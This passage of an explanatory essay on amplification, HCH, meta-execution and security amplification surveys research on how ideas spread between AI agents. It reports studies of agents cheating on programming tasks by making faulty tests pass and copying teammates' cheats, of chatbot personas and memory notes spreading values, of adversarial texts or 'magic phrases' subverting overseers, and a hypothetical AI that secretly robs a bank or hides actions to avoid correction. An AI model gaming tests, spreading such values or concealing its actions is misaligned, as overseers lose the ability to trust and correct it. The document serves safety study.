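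Lopez-Sola and colleagues then asked six of the models about their views, with the finished conversation still in context. The models endorsed moral relativism and the relativity of truth more often than they did in a fresh context, and mechanistic explanations less often. The shift towards moral relativism appeared whether or not the conversation had reached the bliss stage. This is more worrying for a tree than the emoji, because a conversation with no moral purpose changed the answers to moral questions. The evidence is thin, though, because the moral questions followed only one conversation per model, and the instruction that opened the conversation accounted for some of the shift by itself.

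After talking to themselves, most models that had room to improve responded safely to dangerous requests more often. The bliss may have contributed little to this improvement, since a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash harder to misuse.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two models debate each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. They represented each response as a list of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, which left mostly the manner of the response rather than its subject matter. When both debaters were the same model, their last responses landed in a region typical of that model. The squared distance to the nearest other model's region was between 1.5 and 4.1 times the spread within the model's own. The regions also appeared when neither speaker had a side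 to defend.

When different models debated, some influenced their partners more than others did. Claude Haiku pulled its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. These debates measure how much models adopt from each other, though they concern styles of arguing more than conclusions. They also suggest a problem with Kosoy's proposal to build a tree from many people, since the most influential contributors may not have the best judgment. An ordinary tree would limit this influence, because a node sees each reply once instead of debating its author for 20 turns.

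### Cheating that spreads among agents

An idea has an extra advantage if it solves the reader's problem. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, fixing the predictions and analyses before each one. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance with code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

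When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could read any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that work passing the visible tests counted as accepted. Lone agents who received that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team agents who didn't receive it cheated in 4 of 68. How often agents start cheating on their own therefore depends heavily on how the task is worded. A Hugh who tells his copies what sort of answer he will accept may make all of them more likely to come up with a bad one.

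From the second round on, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, marked accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because each team's record came from its own submissions, so an agent who saw a cheat was also more likely to have a problem that encouraged cheating.

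Vaid's planted records give a cleaner test, because only the number of accepted cheats varied. Susceptibility varied widely between models. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used in most of the experiments, cheated, compared with 44% when the record had none. GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had an accepted cheat in view.

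Rejecting the cheat gave partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw them also cheated. Agents that see a rejected cheat still learn a method that works. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the idea survived rewriting, a form of self-repair that the word-for-word messages lacked.

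Warnings worked best early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

To test how far cheating would spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. The share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds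 was 12%.

The habit of cheating carried over only weakly to new agents. Agents who saw an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. This favours weak HCH over strong HCH, in which copies carry their experience into the next exchange.

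These agents all worked side by side on the same problem and read each other's finished work, whereas copies in a tree usually get different subquestions and pass their answers up to one parent. The faulty test also gave every agent a reason to cheat, while Hugh has no such reason to repeat a thought about catastrophe. Still, the adoption rates are high enough to matter. In the toy model, when each node consults ten copies, a rare idea spreads if a node has more than about a 10% chance of adopting it from each copy. Agents cheated more often than that even after seeing a rejected cheat.

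### Chatbot personas that users pass on

People have also helped ideas travel between models. In 2025 Adele Lopez described chatbot personas that claimed to be conscious, wrote a lot about spirals, and encouraged their users to post messages online. Other users then pasted some of these messages into their own chatbots, which took on similar personas. Lopez had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands.

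This account is observational and can't give a rate for either origin or adoption. Lopez collected posts that people had chosen to publish. Nobody counted the conversations in which a persona appeared and the user closed the window, or the pasted messages that had no effect. The posts also rarely show how much prompting came before them. Because the user decides what to save, post and paste, the account can't separate a message's effect on a model from its appeal to a person. In a tree of Hughs, the same mind is affected by a message and decides whether to pass it on.

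The similarity between the personas doesn't show that one produced another, either. Papadopoulos and colleagues found similar vocabulary, such as resonance, nodes and persistence, in the messages they bred to spread. But when they asked Kimi K2.5, which had written those messages, for new ones without any breeding, most of the themes were about as common. Other models did the same, though Llama 3.3 was a notable exception. Many chatbots could therefore arrive at the spiral persona independently, just as many pairs of Claudes arrived at cosmic unity. To tell copying from coincidence, someone would have to paste a persona's message and an ordinary message of the same length into many fresh chats and compare the results.

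Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for self-spreading messages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found several attempts but no sign that any had spread very successfully. Their own messages spread poorly on a copy of the site, where agents trusted strangers less and unrelated posts diluted the message.

Long-term memory could let a persona or a value spread without users' help. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a model that usually behaves well but occasionally leaves a note in its memory urging later instances to share some concern. Influence-seeking values are the most likely to produce such notes, so they would tend to become more common. The essay describes the risk as speculative, with no clear examples found at the time of writing.

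Distillation gives amplification something close to a shared memory, since each new model learns from answers that the previous model helped to write. If one Hugh in a million inserts a favourite idea into his answers, the next model may learn to do so slightly more often. One of Redwood Research's remedies is to return periodically to an earlier version of the system, but in amplification that would also lose the capability gained since then.

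## Meta-execution: answering a question that no node reads whole

In most of these experiments, each agent read the messages it received in full. Christiano's meta-execution lets copies of one agent answer a question even though each copy sees only a few short messages. A 300-page report on flood risk could pass through the tree without any Hugh reading more than a sentence or two at a time, so a letter that works only on someone who reads all of it might have no effect.

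The basic object is a message, which consists of text and pointers. A pointer is a label in square brackets that refers to another message, or to an agent, without showing what it contains. Since messages can point to messages that contain more pointers, a tree of short messages can hold a document of any length. A node starts with one message in view and has four operations:

- look at a message that a pointer refers to
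- create a new agent and get a pointer to it
- send a message to an agent and see the reply
- finish by composing a reply, which goes to whoever asked the question

A node can put pointers in the messages it sends, so it can ask about things it hasn't read. Hugh might write: "Which is the weightiest reason in (the list with first item [green] and remaining items [purple]) according to [blue]?" The part in parentheses becomes a new message, and [blue] is an agent who can compare two reasons. The Hugh who receives this question asks another copy for the weightiest reason in [purple], gets back a pointer, and asks [blue] to compare that reason with [green]. This way, he can find the weightiest of a thousand reasons without reading any of them.

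Messages and agents never change. If Hugh asks for a sorted version of [purple], he gets a pointer to a new list, and [purple] still refers to the old one. Pointers to agents work like the numbered references in strong HCH.

Christiano also describes a version in which nodes divide a budget among their subquestions, as in Ought's taxonomy. The first node receives, say, a billion operations. Each look or message uses one, and the recipient of a message returns any of its share that it doesn't use. A node that runs out must reply at once, though it may reply that it ran out and explain why.

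### A run by hand

Suppose someone gives the tree a short argument for the flood defences and asks whether the conclusion [x] follows from the premises [a] and [b]. The tree stores it as these messages:

| Pointer | Text of the message |
|---|---|
| [a] | If [c], then [d]. |
| [b] | If [e], then [f]. |
| [x] | If [g], then [h]. |
| [c] and [g] | A life counts the same whenever the person lives. |
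| [d] | The charity should choose the project that saves more lives. |
| [e] | The charity should choose the project that can be expected to save more lives. |
| [f] and [h] | The charity should fund the flood defences. |

1. The first Hugh has 100 operations and sees only the question "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" He looks at all three messages and finds three sentences of the form "If this, then that". He can't tell what they are about.
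2. He recognises a familiar pattern. The argument is valid if [c] matches [g], [d] matches [e] and [f] matches [h].
3. He creates a second Hugh, gives him 20 operations and asks whether [c] and [g] make the same claim. The second Hugh reads two sentences about the value of a life, replies yes and returns 18 operations. He doesn't know that the sentences belong to an argument.
4. A third Hugh compares [f] with [h] and also replies yes. He learns that somebody thinks a charity should fund flood defences, but he sees no reasons.
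5. A fourth Hugh compares [d] with [e] and replies no.
6. The first Hugh sends a follow-up question, "How do they differ?", to the fourth Hugh as he is after the exchange. That Hugh still remembers the sentences and replies that one goes by the lives a project saves and the other by the lives it can be expected to save.
7. The first Hugh replies to the original question: "No, unless those two standards always agree."

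The run uses 13 operations and leaves 87. Although no Hugh sees the whole argument, the run exposes a real gap in it. The flood defences have an even chance of saving nobody, in which case the bed nets would have saved more lives.

The claims here were one sentence each, so the second, third and fourth Hughs could read theirs in full. If [d] had been a ten-page statement of the charity's purposes, the fourth Hugh would have seen a few words and some pointers, and would have had to split the comparison among further copies. If a footnote elsewhere in the document had defined "saves" as "can be expected to save", his "no" would have been wrong, and he would have had no reason to look for the footnote.

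### Reading out the answer

The first Hugh replies in ordinary English, but the computer running the tree needs an exact output. Christiano's procedure gets one through more questions: what string the system should output, then what the first character of that string is, then what string remains without it. The questions for each character are what its ASCII code is (the number that represents it in a computer), then whether that number is zero and whether it is even or odd.

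One way to finish is to keep halving the character code, rounding down, until it reaches zero. If the output is "NO", the first code is 78, and the halves are 39, 19, 9, 4, 2, 1 and 0. Eight questions about whether the number is zero and seven about whether it is even determine the letter N. Every reply should be yes or no, and the program repeats the question if it gets anything else. No program has to interpret a paragraph of Hugh's prose, but the copies who answer these small questions also have to be honest.

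### Why nothing changes, and what the first question is

Meta-execution closely resembles Lisp, a programming language in which programs can work by computing new values and leaving the old ones alone. Christiano chose this style, called functional programming, because he could see no general rule for when a node should be allowed to alter something that others are using. Suppose one Hugh keeps a list of moral considerations sorted by importance, and another Hugh, who needs it sorted alphabetically, rearranges it. Whether the second Hugh did something wrong depends on conventions about who may edit what. Every ordinary program has its own conventions, but a tree would need conventions that suit all possible questions, and Hugh would have to know them from the start. If nothing can change, Hugh needs only the idea of an accurate and helpful reply, which he already has.

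A further benefit, which Christiano doesn't mention, is that a Hugh who has turned against his task can't secretly rewrite the material other copies are reading. He can still do harm through his replies, which may include pointers to messages he has written.

Ought (2018) checked that people could run any program in this style. Derek Elkins, an engineer there, built a prototype called Affable that records a person's actions and reuses them whenever the same situation comes up. He then answered the question "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for two tiny expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions that can express any computation. After that, Affable could evaluate every other expression without him, including ones whose evaluation never finishes. So if a tree fails on a moral question, the obstacle is finding small steps that add up to an answer, since the framework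 can already run any program.

Christiano summarises meta-execution as functional programming with natural-language annotations, plus strong HCH, plus a level of indirection. The indirection is in the first message. The run above started from the question about [x], but full meta-execution always starts from something like "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" Here [blue] points to the question about [x], and [red] points to whatever the system remembers from earlier.

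One effect of the indirection is that the tree implements a complete agent rather than answering a single question. It takes an input and a state and returns an action and a new state, so trainers can distil it and replace the original agent with the result. Another effect is that the first Hugh sees the same words whatever the user has sent, and he can ask a copy what kind of request [blue] is before anyone opens it. Liam Donovan, a reader, suggested that functional programming and HCH mainly make the system more capable, while the indirection mainly makes it more secure. That seems a reasonable guess, though the first effect also matters for capability.

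### Whether people can work in pieces

Ought's early experiments tried to find out how to test this. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions on a web app called Mosaic, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In most sessions they answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, with about 90 seconds per person for each piece of work. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few. The time limits also made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limits on how much each person could read and write, such as 400 characters. It concluded that the method seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

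A parallel experiment, Relay, used a chain instead of a tree. Each participant worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes and then left notes for the next. In about 47 hours of work they attempted 40 puzzles and solved four. Some of the participants could not have solved the puzzles alone, so the result is weak evidence about division of labour itself. But in the longest chain, which had 41 participants, a mistake in one line of code survived to the end because nobody had time both to understand the program and to find the error.

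In 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that interesting tasks had required enormous trees and that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read only 650 characters, far less than the review. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts replied to each question, and a different judge chose between their replies in the same way. The experts could lie about anything except quotations from the review.

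Ought hadn't shown that this worked reliably. Good strategies didn't emerge as people played, and the trees still grew too large. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, without reaching an answer. This was the only one of Ought's tests described here that included someone acting in bad faith, but he was trying to win a game about a review, not to turn the judges against their task.

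Ought (2020) then tried a simpler design with Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, along with supporting subclaims and quotations. Another expert chose quotations that undermined them. Judges who hadn't seen the review each rated a single step, such as whether the quotations supported a subclaim. The procedure accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

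Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the arguments split into steps, the procedure at its best settings accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones. That is encouraging for a cautious system, but Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and they came close to giving the most sceptical judge of each step a veto. At more ordinary settings, only 60% of accepted claims were true. Accuracy was 69% for arguments with two levels and 65% for arguments with one, a difference too small to show that more depth helped.

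Requiring every step to pass also makes sound arguments more likely to fail as they get longer. These arguments averaged about four steps. If judges independently accepted each sound step 90% of the time, a sound four-step argument would pass 66% of the time, and a sound 40-step argument would pass 1.5% of the time.

The mistakes are more instructive than the scores. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. Quotations calling them "rich kids" and "slumming brats" seemed to support it, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The clues to this were scattered through a review of several thousand characters, and no 200-character quotation could correct the impression. In another review, the critic conveyed approval through a long description of a woman's bad day in which no single sentence was positive. Passages like these are common in moral argument. If the donor's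 letter mentions an obligation ironically, a Hugh who reads only that sentence may report that the donor believes in it.

Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, which Ought blamed partly on unclear instructions. Copies of Hugh would disagree less, but they could still share a misreading.

### Models that work from a pointer

Ought also tried to automate dividing questions with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The system broke complicated questions into web searches and answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Much stronger models now work in a similar way without special training.

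*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores the user's input as a variable in a Python session. The model receives the input's length, a short stretch from its beginning and instructions for reaching the rest. It then writes code that searches the text, splits it and calls a model on the pieces, often inside a loop. The program shows the model only a small part of what the code prints. The variable serves as a pointer, but unlike Christiano's messages, the session's variables can change.

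This works very well on inputs that are too long for a model to read whole. When questions came with 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens, GPT-5 alone couldn't take in the input and scored zero, while the recursive version scored 91.3. Two other tasks test whether deeper recursion helps. In OOLONG, the model has to label nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results, and in OOLONG-Pairs it has to combine pairs of entries. At depth 0 the model can write code but can't call a model, at depth 1 it can call a plain model, and at greater depths the models it calls can call models too.

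| Model and task | Reads input directly | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5, which used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its calls, improved with every extra level on the harder task. Extra levels did not help Qwen3-Coder because it was less reliable at each step. It often wrote faulty code, and the models it called at greater depths made the same kind of mistake.

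*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of this with two other models and 20 questions per condition. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0% when it read the input directly, 42.1% at depth 1 and 33.7% at depth 2. The jump from 0% overstates the gain, because in an early run DeepSeek had found the answers when reading directly but written them in the wrong format. Kimi K2, which could already handle the full text, fell from 86.6% to 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2.

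One of the failures Wang reports would be serious in a tree. DeepSeek had to find some "magic numbers" hidden in a text, and at depth 2 it once returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it knew from training. A Hugh who loses track of the message he should be examining could likewise answer from his existing opinions, and the error would be harder to notice on a moral question.

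How a problem is divided matters a great deal. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive model, but its score on the mathematics problems dropped from 26.0% to 5.6%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to divide the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%. In a tree, Hugh has to come up with such hints himself.

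Some later designs have moved closer to Christiano's. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) replaces arbitrary model-written code with a small, fixed set of tested operations that split the input, apply the model to each part, filter the results and combine them. The maximum number of calls is known before the run begins. This design is easier to audit but leaves a node less room to work out its own approach. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines recursion through special markers for opening a subquestion and returning an answer. Such a process might never finish, so the experiments impose a step limit, much like Christiano's budget.

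Training a model on less context can also help it generalize. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on records of recursive problem-solving. Some models saw the whole record at each step, and others saw only the current subproblem. With enough training data, both did well on new problems of the same kind. On somewhat longer problems, the accuracy of the models that saw the whole record collapsed, while the others stayed accurate. The whole-record models had learned shortcuts, such as copying an intermediate result that happened to equal the final answer in training. A model that sees only its own subproblem can't learn a shortcut that depends on the surrounding text.

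Their argument assumes that the right answer to a subproblem depends only on the subproblem's description. This is true of arithmetic but wasn't true of Ought's film reviews. In the charity tree, the copy who judged that neighbours have a stronger claim than strangers didn't know that the question was about a charity's beneficiaries. If that fact should have changed his answer, hiding it made the answer worse. A node can include more context in its subquestions, but then the copies have to read more.

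Zhang and colleagues write that the best ways to build guardrails for recursive models remain "highly underexplored", and none of these benchmarks include a text written to subvert its reader. Their design would offer little protection against one, because the top model reads the opening of the input and the models it calls can receive pieces long enough to hold the donor's entire letter. The design is meant to let a model work through more text than it can read at once, whereas meta-execution also limits how much any one node reads. A direct test would hide such a letter in a long file and count how often the final answer changed as the pieces shrank from 20,000 characters to 200.

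## Security amplification: making harmful inputs harder to find

Breaking a flood report into small pieces helps only if it makes the tree harder to subvert, so Christiano needed a way to measure that difficulty. He defines an agent's security as the difficulty of finding an input on which it behaves badly, meaning that it fails to do even roughly what the person asking wants. He prefers this measure to the share of random inputs that cause bad behavior, because if finding a bad input takes more effort than anyone can put in, the agent will in practice never receive one.

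Security amplification combines copies of an agent into a group, making harmful inputs harder to find than they are for a single copy. One copy might answer in a second, while the group takes a day. Each round ends with distillation, but the model doesn't have to get smarter in the process. Christiano hoped that each round would remove more of the weaknesses that the first model inherited from Hugh.

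### Why the difficulty has to multiply

Christiano wants each round of amplification to multiply the difficulty of finding a harmful input by a constant factor. Suppose an attacker has to try 10⁸ inputs to find one that turns Hugh against his task. Doubling that number each round would multiply it by about a million after twenty rounds. Adding 10⁸ tries each round would raise it only to 2.1 billion, and an attacker with 21 times the computing power could make up the difference. Difficulty has no single scale, since a text that no person would think of may be easy for a program to find, and Christiano would accept any reasonable measure that grows by a constant factor. He also needs a fairly secure agent to begin with, because a group can't do much if ordinary questions often turn its members against their task. He thinks a careful person is secure enough.

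One reason to want so much security is that the tree's own searches can turn up harmful inputs. If Hugh has a program rank a billion arguments by how convincing he would find them, the few that could corrupt his judgment will probably be near the top. Christiano thinks that systems will have to search over many options to compete with less careful ones, so he wants to fix the weaknesses rather than give up searching. Wei Dai replied that a search run by the overseer is at least safer than one built into training, because the overseer knows the situation and can decide how many candidates to try and how to avoid generating dangerous ones.

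### The magic phrase

Meta-execution is Christiano's main candidate for security amplification. In meta-execution, what a node sees depends partly on the input, which an attacker may control, and partly on how other copies of Hugh chose to present it. Those copies are trying to avoid showing anyone something harmful, so the attacker must also get past their efforts.

Christiano's simplest example is a magic phrase. Suppose Hugh turns against his task whenever he reads the words "not playing solitaire", and the donor's letter contains the sentence "The mayor was not playing solitaire." Nobody at the charity knows about this weakness. If they did, they could ban the phrase, but Christiano wants a defence that works even when the attacker is cleverer than the defenders and has found a flaw they haven't. Meta-execution might handle the sentence like this:

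1. A Hugh receives a pointer, [s], and the question "What does [s] claim?" He doesn't open [s].
2. He asks other copies to find the spaces by looking at one character at a time. They return a list of six pointers, one for each word.
3. Six more copies read one word each and remain available to answer questions about it.
4. The first Hugh asks each of them what kind of word it is. He learns that one names a person, one is a negation and two together describe an activity.
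5. He writes a new message: "[person] does not have the property [z]". The pointer [z] leads to "is doing [activity]".
6. When somebody asks whether the sentence bears on the flood risk, he passes on a question about whether [activity] has anything to do with rivers. The answer is no.

The tree has understood the sentence well enough to discard it, and no Hugh has seen the three words together.

Christiano also considers a harder version in which just thinking of the phrase is enough to make Hugh fail. If Hugh saw the sentence one letter at a time, he might guess the rest after "not playing so" and fail. In meta-execution, a copy who knows that somebody wasn't doing something, and then learns that the activity was a card game for one person, might also think of the phrase on his own. Christiano suggests making the copies behave unpredictably, so that an attacker can't force any of them to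 produce an exact and unusual phrase.

As an invented example, suppose a group that handles the sentence has to express three ideas, and its members choose at random among five ways of putting each. They would choose the magic words one time in 125, or 0.8%. The donor's letter used to turn every copy who read it, but now it turns a group only occasionally and at random, and voting can repair that kind of failure. If two sound groups can always overrule a bad one, a vote among three groups fails about 0.02% of the time. A large tree might handle a thousand such sentences, which would make the chance of at least one failure about 17%. A second layer of voting cuts this to about 0.01%. Christiano likewise expects reliability amplification to deal with magic phrases that turn up by chance.

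The defence works only if the phrase is rare. If Hugh failed whenever he saw the words "one more", rephrasing wouldn't keep them out of the tree, and Christiano would say that Hugh wasn't secure enough to start with. Reading a thousand-word letter one word at a time would also be very slow. Christiano would spread the work over several rounds, with one group learning to handle a letter sentence by sentence and a later group learning to handle sentences word by word.

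A magic phrase is the easiest kind of attack to disrupt because it depends on exact wording, but a persuasive argument can still work after repeated paraphrasing.

### Measuring the complexity of a question

Christiano later tried to state the hope more exactly. Imagine asking Hugh to come up with a question at random. He might type random characters, think of something in his own life, or divide all possible questions into categories and flip coins to choose among them. Half the time, he uses one particular method: he picks a random question, imagines a tree answering it, and takes one of the subquestions at random. Let µ(Q) be the probability that he ends up with the question Q. The complexity of Q is then

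k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, a question that Hugh would produce once in a thousand tries has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one he would produce once in 10⁸ tries has about 27.

Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on Hugh. Let k⁰ be the complexity below which questions are too simple to break down any further. Christiano calls these the foundational questions. He hopes that kᴬ > k⁰, and he argues as follows:

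1. If kᴬ > k⁰, all the foundational questions are safe.
2. The tree can break any question more complex than k⁰ into strictly simpler ones.
3. It therefore breaks an input as complex as the simplest attack into pieces that are too simple to be attacks.
4. If the group behaves well whenever all its members do, the simplest attack on the group is more complex than kᴬ.

The gain from one round depends on how much simpler the pieces are than the whole input. If every piece is at least one bit simpler, the group can withstand any input less than one bit above kᴬ. One bit is a factor of two in probability, so a fixed gain in bits per round gives the constant factor that Christiano wants.

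The second step needs the most defence, and the odd method that Hugh uses half the time is there to support it. Suppose a tree asks N subquestions about every question, and the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on all lead to the same subquestion, Q′. Hugh can arrive at Q′ by picking any of those questions and then choosing Q′ from its N subquestions. Therefore

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

The 2 is there because he uses this method only half the time. Q′ is simpler than the original question Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q), and the formula guarantees this whenever Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the sum. With 16 subquestions, 1/(2N) is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵. Someone who sees only Q′ must have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which question it came from, so each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the original.

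Hugh's question about whether a life counts for less because the person will live later could come from a question about flood defences, nuclear waste, pensions or the climate. If 100 equally likely questions lead to it, it is at least 100/32 (about three) times as likely as any one of them, which makes it at least 1.6 bits simpler. A question about what this charity owes the families in this particular valley might come from only three questions. The formula then guarantees only that the subquestion is at least 3/32 as likely as the original, so it could be more complex.

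This puts security in conflict with accuracy. Ought's judges misread film reviews because they saw quotations out of context. The obvious remedy is to include more context in each subquestion, but that makes it easier to guess where the subquestion came from, which weakens the security guarantee.

Christiano wrote that there was "no way that this is the right definition" of complexity and expected somebody to find a better one. He thinks an important ingredient will be a way of dividing questions so that any small set of subquestions could have come from a much larger set of questions. Mathematicians call a network with this property a small-set expander. A small set of questions that arose almost entirely from one another, like Steiner's attractors, would violate this property.

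The function µ describes how Hugh would come up with questions, but a real attacker like the donor may have a program that models Hugh's weaknesses. Christiano extends the definition of complexity to cover the donor's method. If the donor produces letter Q with probability η(Q), the method's complexity is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all letters. This is roughly the logarithm of the number of tries Hugh would need to match one of the donor's. The definition measures the donor's skill on the same scale as the questions, but it doesn't limit that skill.

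### How small the questions must be

Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ queries would contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰. He wasn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. He had in mind an overseer who is a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher and has heard about every danger anyone could think of.

He based the lower figure on how many queries people could test. Someone who thinks of a new query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week gets through about 200,000 a year, and ten people get through two million. He guesses that testers looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which makes two million deliberate attempts equivalent to between 20 million and two billion random ones. Ten testers would therefore need five years to cover the equivalent of 10⁸ random queries at the bottom of that range,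 and under three weeks at the top. Christiano would be surprised if they found an attack on a careful overseer, and if they did, he thinks they could probably strengthen the overseer against it.

William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, worked out in 2018 how much a node could read under these limits. The table gives his rough equivalents.

| What the node reads | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
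|---|---|---|
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

Udell's limit of 280 characters allows about 10⁸⁴ plausible messages, which is far looser than even Christiano's unsafe figure. Hugh's question about later lives has twelve words, slightly too many for Christiano's safe figure.

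Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and reads as much of the input and the other copies' replies as time allows. Hugh was a high-bandwidth overseer in the charity example. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only messages of a few words from a small fixed set, and passes everything else along as pointers. The limit has to apply to everything a node reads, because Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages. A node that reads three messages, each from a set of 10⁸, has read one of 10²⁴ possible sequences.

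If only 10⁸ inputs can ever reach a node, people could in principle check its response to every one, so designers would no longer have to guess how clever the attacker is. At 30 seconds per input, this would take about 500 person-years. Checking 10³⁰ inputs at a billion per second would take about 30 trillion years.

Saunders thinks readers can easily become overconfident by mixing up the two kinds of overseer. They may find amplification plausible while picturing a sensible person with a day to think, and then count Christiano's optimism as further evidence. But the version Christiano thinks most likely to work uses low-bandwidth oversight, about which most readers have no intuitions. Saunders became more nervous about the approach once he understood this.

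### What a few words leave out

If a node can receive only 10⁸ different inputs, designers can record what Hugh does with each one and replace him with the resulting lookup table. The table covers every possible input, so it never needs common sense to handle a new one. Saunders argues that anyone who doubts that a huge number of lookup tables could do a task by passing short messages to each other should also doubt that a tree of low-bandwidth Hughs could do it.

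A tree loses some skills when its nodes can read only small pieces of the input. Wei Dai gave the example of translation. A fluent speaker of French and English has learned from an enormous number of sentences, but can use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence and seeing what translation comes to mind. A tree whose nodes can't read whole sentences therefore loses this skill. Christiano accepts this loss, and expects that after enough rounds of amplification the system may know no French and may offer only advice such as consulting a dictionary. He calls such a restricted node an "impoverished overseer" and hopes that large enough groups of them could still solve arbitrarily hard problems by learning what they need from outside sources.

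Christiano has tried something similar with images. Two players, one of them honest, argue about what an image shows and support each claim with simpler ones, such as that two lines meet at a certain angle to form an ear. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. He played three rounds and concluded that the honest player can win quite easily. But three informal games are weak evidence, and the players could see the whole image, which no node in a low-bandwidth tree can do.

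Dai argues that the skill of being helpful may be lost in the same way as the skill of translating. When he tries to be corrigible, he builds a picture of the other person, uses it to interpret the request, and weighs the request against that person's values and their need to stay in control. He can't fully explain how he does this. A tree that handles requests a few words at a time would lack this unspoken knowledge, so he expects it would take ambiguous language too literally without noticing that anything was wrong.

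The tree could instead learn about helpfulness from people outside it, but Dai thinks this doesn't solve the problem. If it learns from them in large chunks, it risks corrupting them and then learning from their corrupted answers. If it learns in small chunks, it again misses the same unspoken knowledge. He saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

Christiano replied that much of this concerns competence. Dai had imagined asking an AI for money and finding that it had secretly robbed a bank because it didn't know he would object. Christiano would count that as a mistake by an agent that was still trying to help, and he expects a competent agent to avoid such an obvious mistake. He cares mainly that the agent doesn't hide things to avoid being corrected. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that an agent that sees only a few words at a time can recognise when it is hiding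 something. One reader suggested testing this by having an expert recommend deceptive actions to an agent in a simulated environment, to see whether a tree working in small pieces would notice.

A low-bandwidth tree also needs explicit rules for philosophy. In a high-bandwidth tree, Hugh can read a summary of the case and use his judgment about an unfamiliar question. Saunders points out that for a tree of lookup tables, somebody would have to write down beforehand how to do philosophy, in steps of a few words each. Christiano uses the term "core" for the small set of answers from which all other reasoning would follow. He expects it to contain the way people work out philosophical questions rather than the answers. He thinks that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use a core people understand, and about a 50% chance that it will use a messy one learned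 from human behaviour.

### Well-behaved parts in a badly behaved whole

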